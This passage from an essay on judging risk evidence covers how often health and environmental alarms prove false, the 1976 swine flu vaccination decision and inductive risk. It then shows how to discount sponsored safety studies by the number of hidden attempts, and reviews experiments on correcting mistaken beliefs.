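About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers. Critics had called acid rain harmless, for example, but a US government research programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce forests. In another third, which included mobile phones, the evidence was inconclusive. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation and measures that reduced one risk while increasing another.

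The 88 cases were not a random sample, so four in 88 is not the rate at which alarms prove false. Most came from a few books by people sceptical of health scares. One was Steven Milloy, who had run the "sound science" coalition that Philip Morris helped to create. Critics would presumably choose their strongest examples, so it is striking that so few proved to be false alarms. But their books leave out the alarms that everyone accepts were justified and any that nobody wrote about.

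The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. The WHO's cancer agency, for example, had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic". Among the settled cases, four were false alarms and roughly 29 were real dangers, so about one in eight was false.

Counting only fears that led to regulation also leaves out many mistaken ones. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, though large studies found no link. Hansen and colleagues classed this as an "unregulated alarm" because health agencies never restricted the vaccine, but it is a clear example of unfounded public fear.

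Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the classification relied on questionable criteria, with many highly uncertain risks labelled "real" when nobody had shown any harm. If so, some of the 29 "real" cases are unsettled, and the share of false alarms is higher than one in eight.

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies that mostly show the harm of acting too late. In every case in the first volume, authorities had early warnings and failed to act. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. One chapter of the second volume concludes that governments have too often put off prevention because they lacked "convincing" evidence. These cases show that delay can be disastrous, but not how often waiting is a mistake, because they are mostly examples of late responses.

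### How much evidence is enough

Acting on an alarm can be sensible even if the alarm proves false. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. The government committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

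The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If a precaution costs C and would prevent harm worth L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of the harm is greater than

C/L.

If vaccination would have prevented a repeat of the $3.9 billion in damage from 1968, it was worth $135 million as long as the probability of an epidemic was above 3.5 per cent (135/3,900). If it would have prevented only half the damage, the threshold was 7 per cent. Officials believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they had reason to think the probability was higher than that.

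It might have been better to make the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer, as one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing it would then take too long. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis beyond doubt, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

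Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can instead report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that scientists have to make such judgements before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, pathologists had to decide which growths in rats' livers were tumours. Counting the doubtful ones risks a false alarm, and ignoring them risks missing a real danger. Other pathologists later re-examined the slides, and a panel funded by the paper industry counted fewer tumours than the original study had. Scientists can still follow Jeffrey's advice when they report their results, but they can't avoid the earlier choices.

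A sponsor can also benefit from changing the standard of proof, without altering any results. Suppose an agency would restrict a product once harm is more likely than not, meaning the odds of harm exceed 1 to 1. If the industry persuades the agency to wait for 95 per cent certainty, the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the evidence has to be 19 times as strong. Bero lists changing scientific standards among eight strategies that cigarette companies used. Philip Morris, for example, proposed disregarding relative risks below 2.

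People who favour precaution can shift the standard in the other direction. Hansen and colleagues count a suspected danger as a false alarm only when there is strong evidence that it isn't real. That is reasonable if missing a real danger is the worse mistake, but it partly explains why they found so few false alarms.

The standard of proof matters less when a cheap precaution can reduce the risk. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form carcinogens in the body. A ban might have let botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, return. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within about 20 years, nitrite levels in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of what they had been.

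### How far to discount a reassuring study

Suppose a company announces that its product has passed a safety test, which safe products pass with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the pass multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Someone who thought the product equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now be 82 per cent confident that it is safe.

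That calculation assumes that the company ran one test and would have published a failure. Registering the test in advance makes both assumptions easier to check. If the company can run the test k times and publish only a pass, the odds change by

(1 − 0.1ᵏ)/(1 − 0.8ᵏ),

because it can announce a success unless all k attempts fail.

| Attempts the company could make | Chance of a published pass if safe | Chance of a published pass if unsafe | Odds of safety multiplied by | Confidence, starting from 50% |
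|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 53% |

With five attempts, the published pass is still genuine, but it is hardly evidence of safety. The full record might be strong evidence that the product is unsafe, since one pass and four failures would be about 900 times as likely from an unsafe product as from a safe one.

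Five attempts is plausible, since Tamar Oostrom's data suggested about four antidepressant trials for every one with known results. Usually nobody outside the company knows how many attempts there were. Someone who thinks one attempt and five attempts equally likely should multiply the odds by about 2.2. A study with an unknown history therefore deserves some weight, but less than one known to be the only attempt.

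The discount on a sponsored study depends on whether the sponsor could have hidden a failure, so company funding alone doesn't justify a discount. Waymo has an interest in its safety figures, but American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes, so it has little room to publish only the good results. A company's report of harm from its own product also deserves full weight. In this example, a failed test cuts the odds that the product is safe to one-eighth of what they were.

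The same reasoning applies to alarming results. When a study measures many outcomes, chance alone will often produce an alarming result, as the phone experiments illustrate. An alarming finding from a single registered test is therefore much stronger evidence than the same finding picked from 20 tests.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Absolute figures are among the best-tested ways to correct a false impression of risk, and they worked well in the BBC News experiment on mushrooms. A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues compared relative and absolute statements of the same benefit. The relative version was more persuasive by about 0.66 standard deviations, meaning the average person who read it was more persuaded than roughly three-quarters of those who read the absolute version. But people understood the two about equally well, so absolute figures may correct an exaggerated impression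 without improving understanding of the numbers.

Telling readers who paid for a study also changes how they judge it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the funder and the quality of the methods. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had paid for the trial as when the government had. The doctors discounted rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. They should have discounted the rigorous ones less, because a large registered trial leaves a sponsor fewer ways to hide a failure.

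Some researchers have tried warning people about manipulation before they meet it. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues gave 2,167 Americans different messages about climate change. Those who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a misleading petition against the consensus, the gain disappeared. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about 6.5 points of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about 13. The experiment measured beliefs right afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

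Evidence from smoking suggests that such warnings can affect behaviour. From 2000 the American "truth" campaign, which the 1998 tobacco settlement paid for, told teenagers that cigarette companies were manipulating them. Sunstein thinks that advertisements of this kind work because nobody wants to be a dupe. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared areas where teenagers saw more or less of the campaign. Smoking among American students fell from 25.3 to 18 per cent between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22 per cent of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Areas with more advertising may have differed in other ways, and the campaign also contained facts about health, so the warning about manipulation may not explain the whole effect.

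The court-ordered statements by the cigarette companies are harder to assess. The companies also had to post them on their websites, as Camargo notes. Onyema Greg Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues (2019) found that about 40 per cent of American adults had seen them by the spring of 2018, but that figure doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. The statements appeared across the whole country at once, so researchers had no region without them to use as a comparison. The court could have measured their effect by having the companies publish them in some states a few months before the others.
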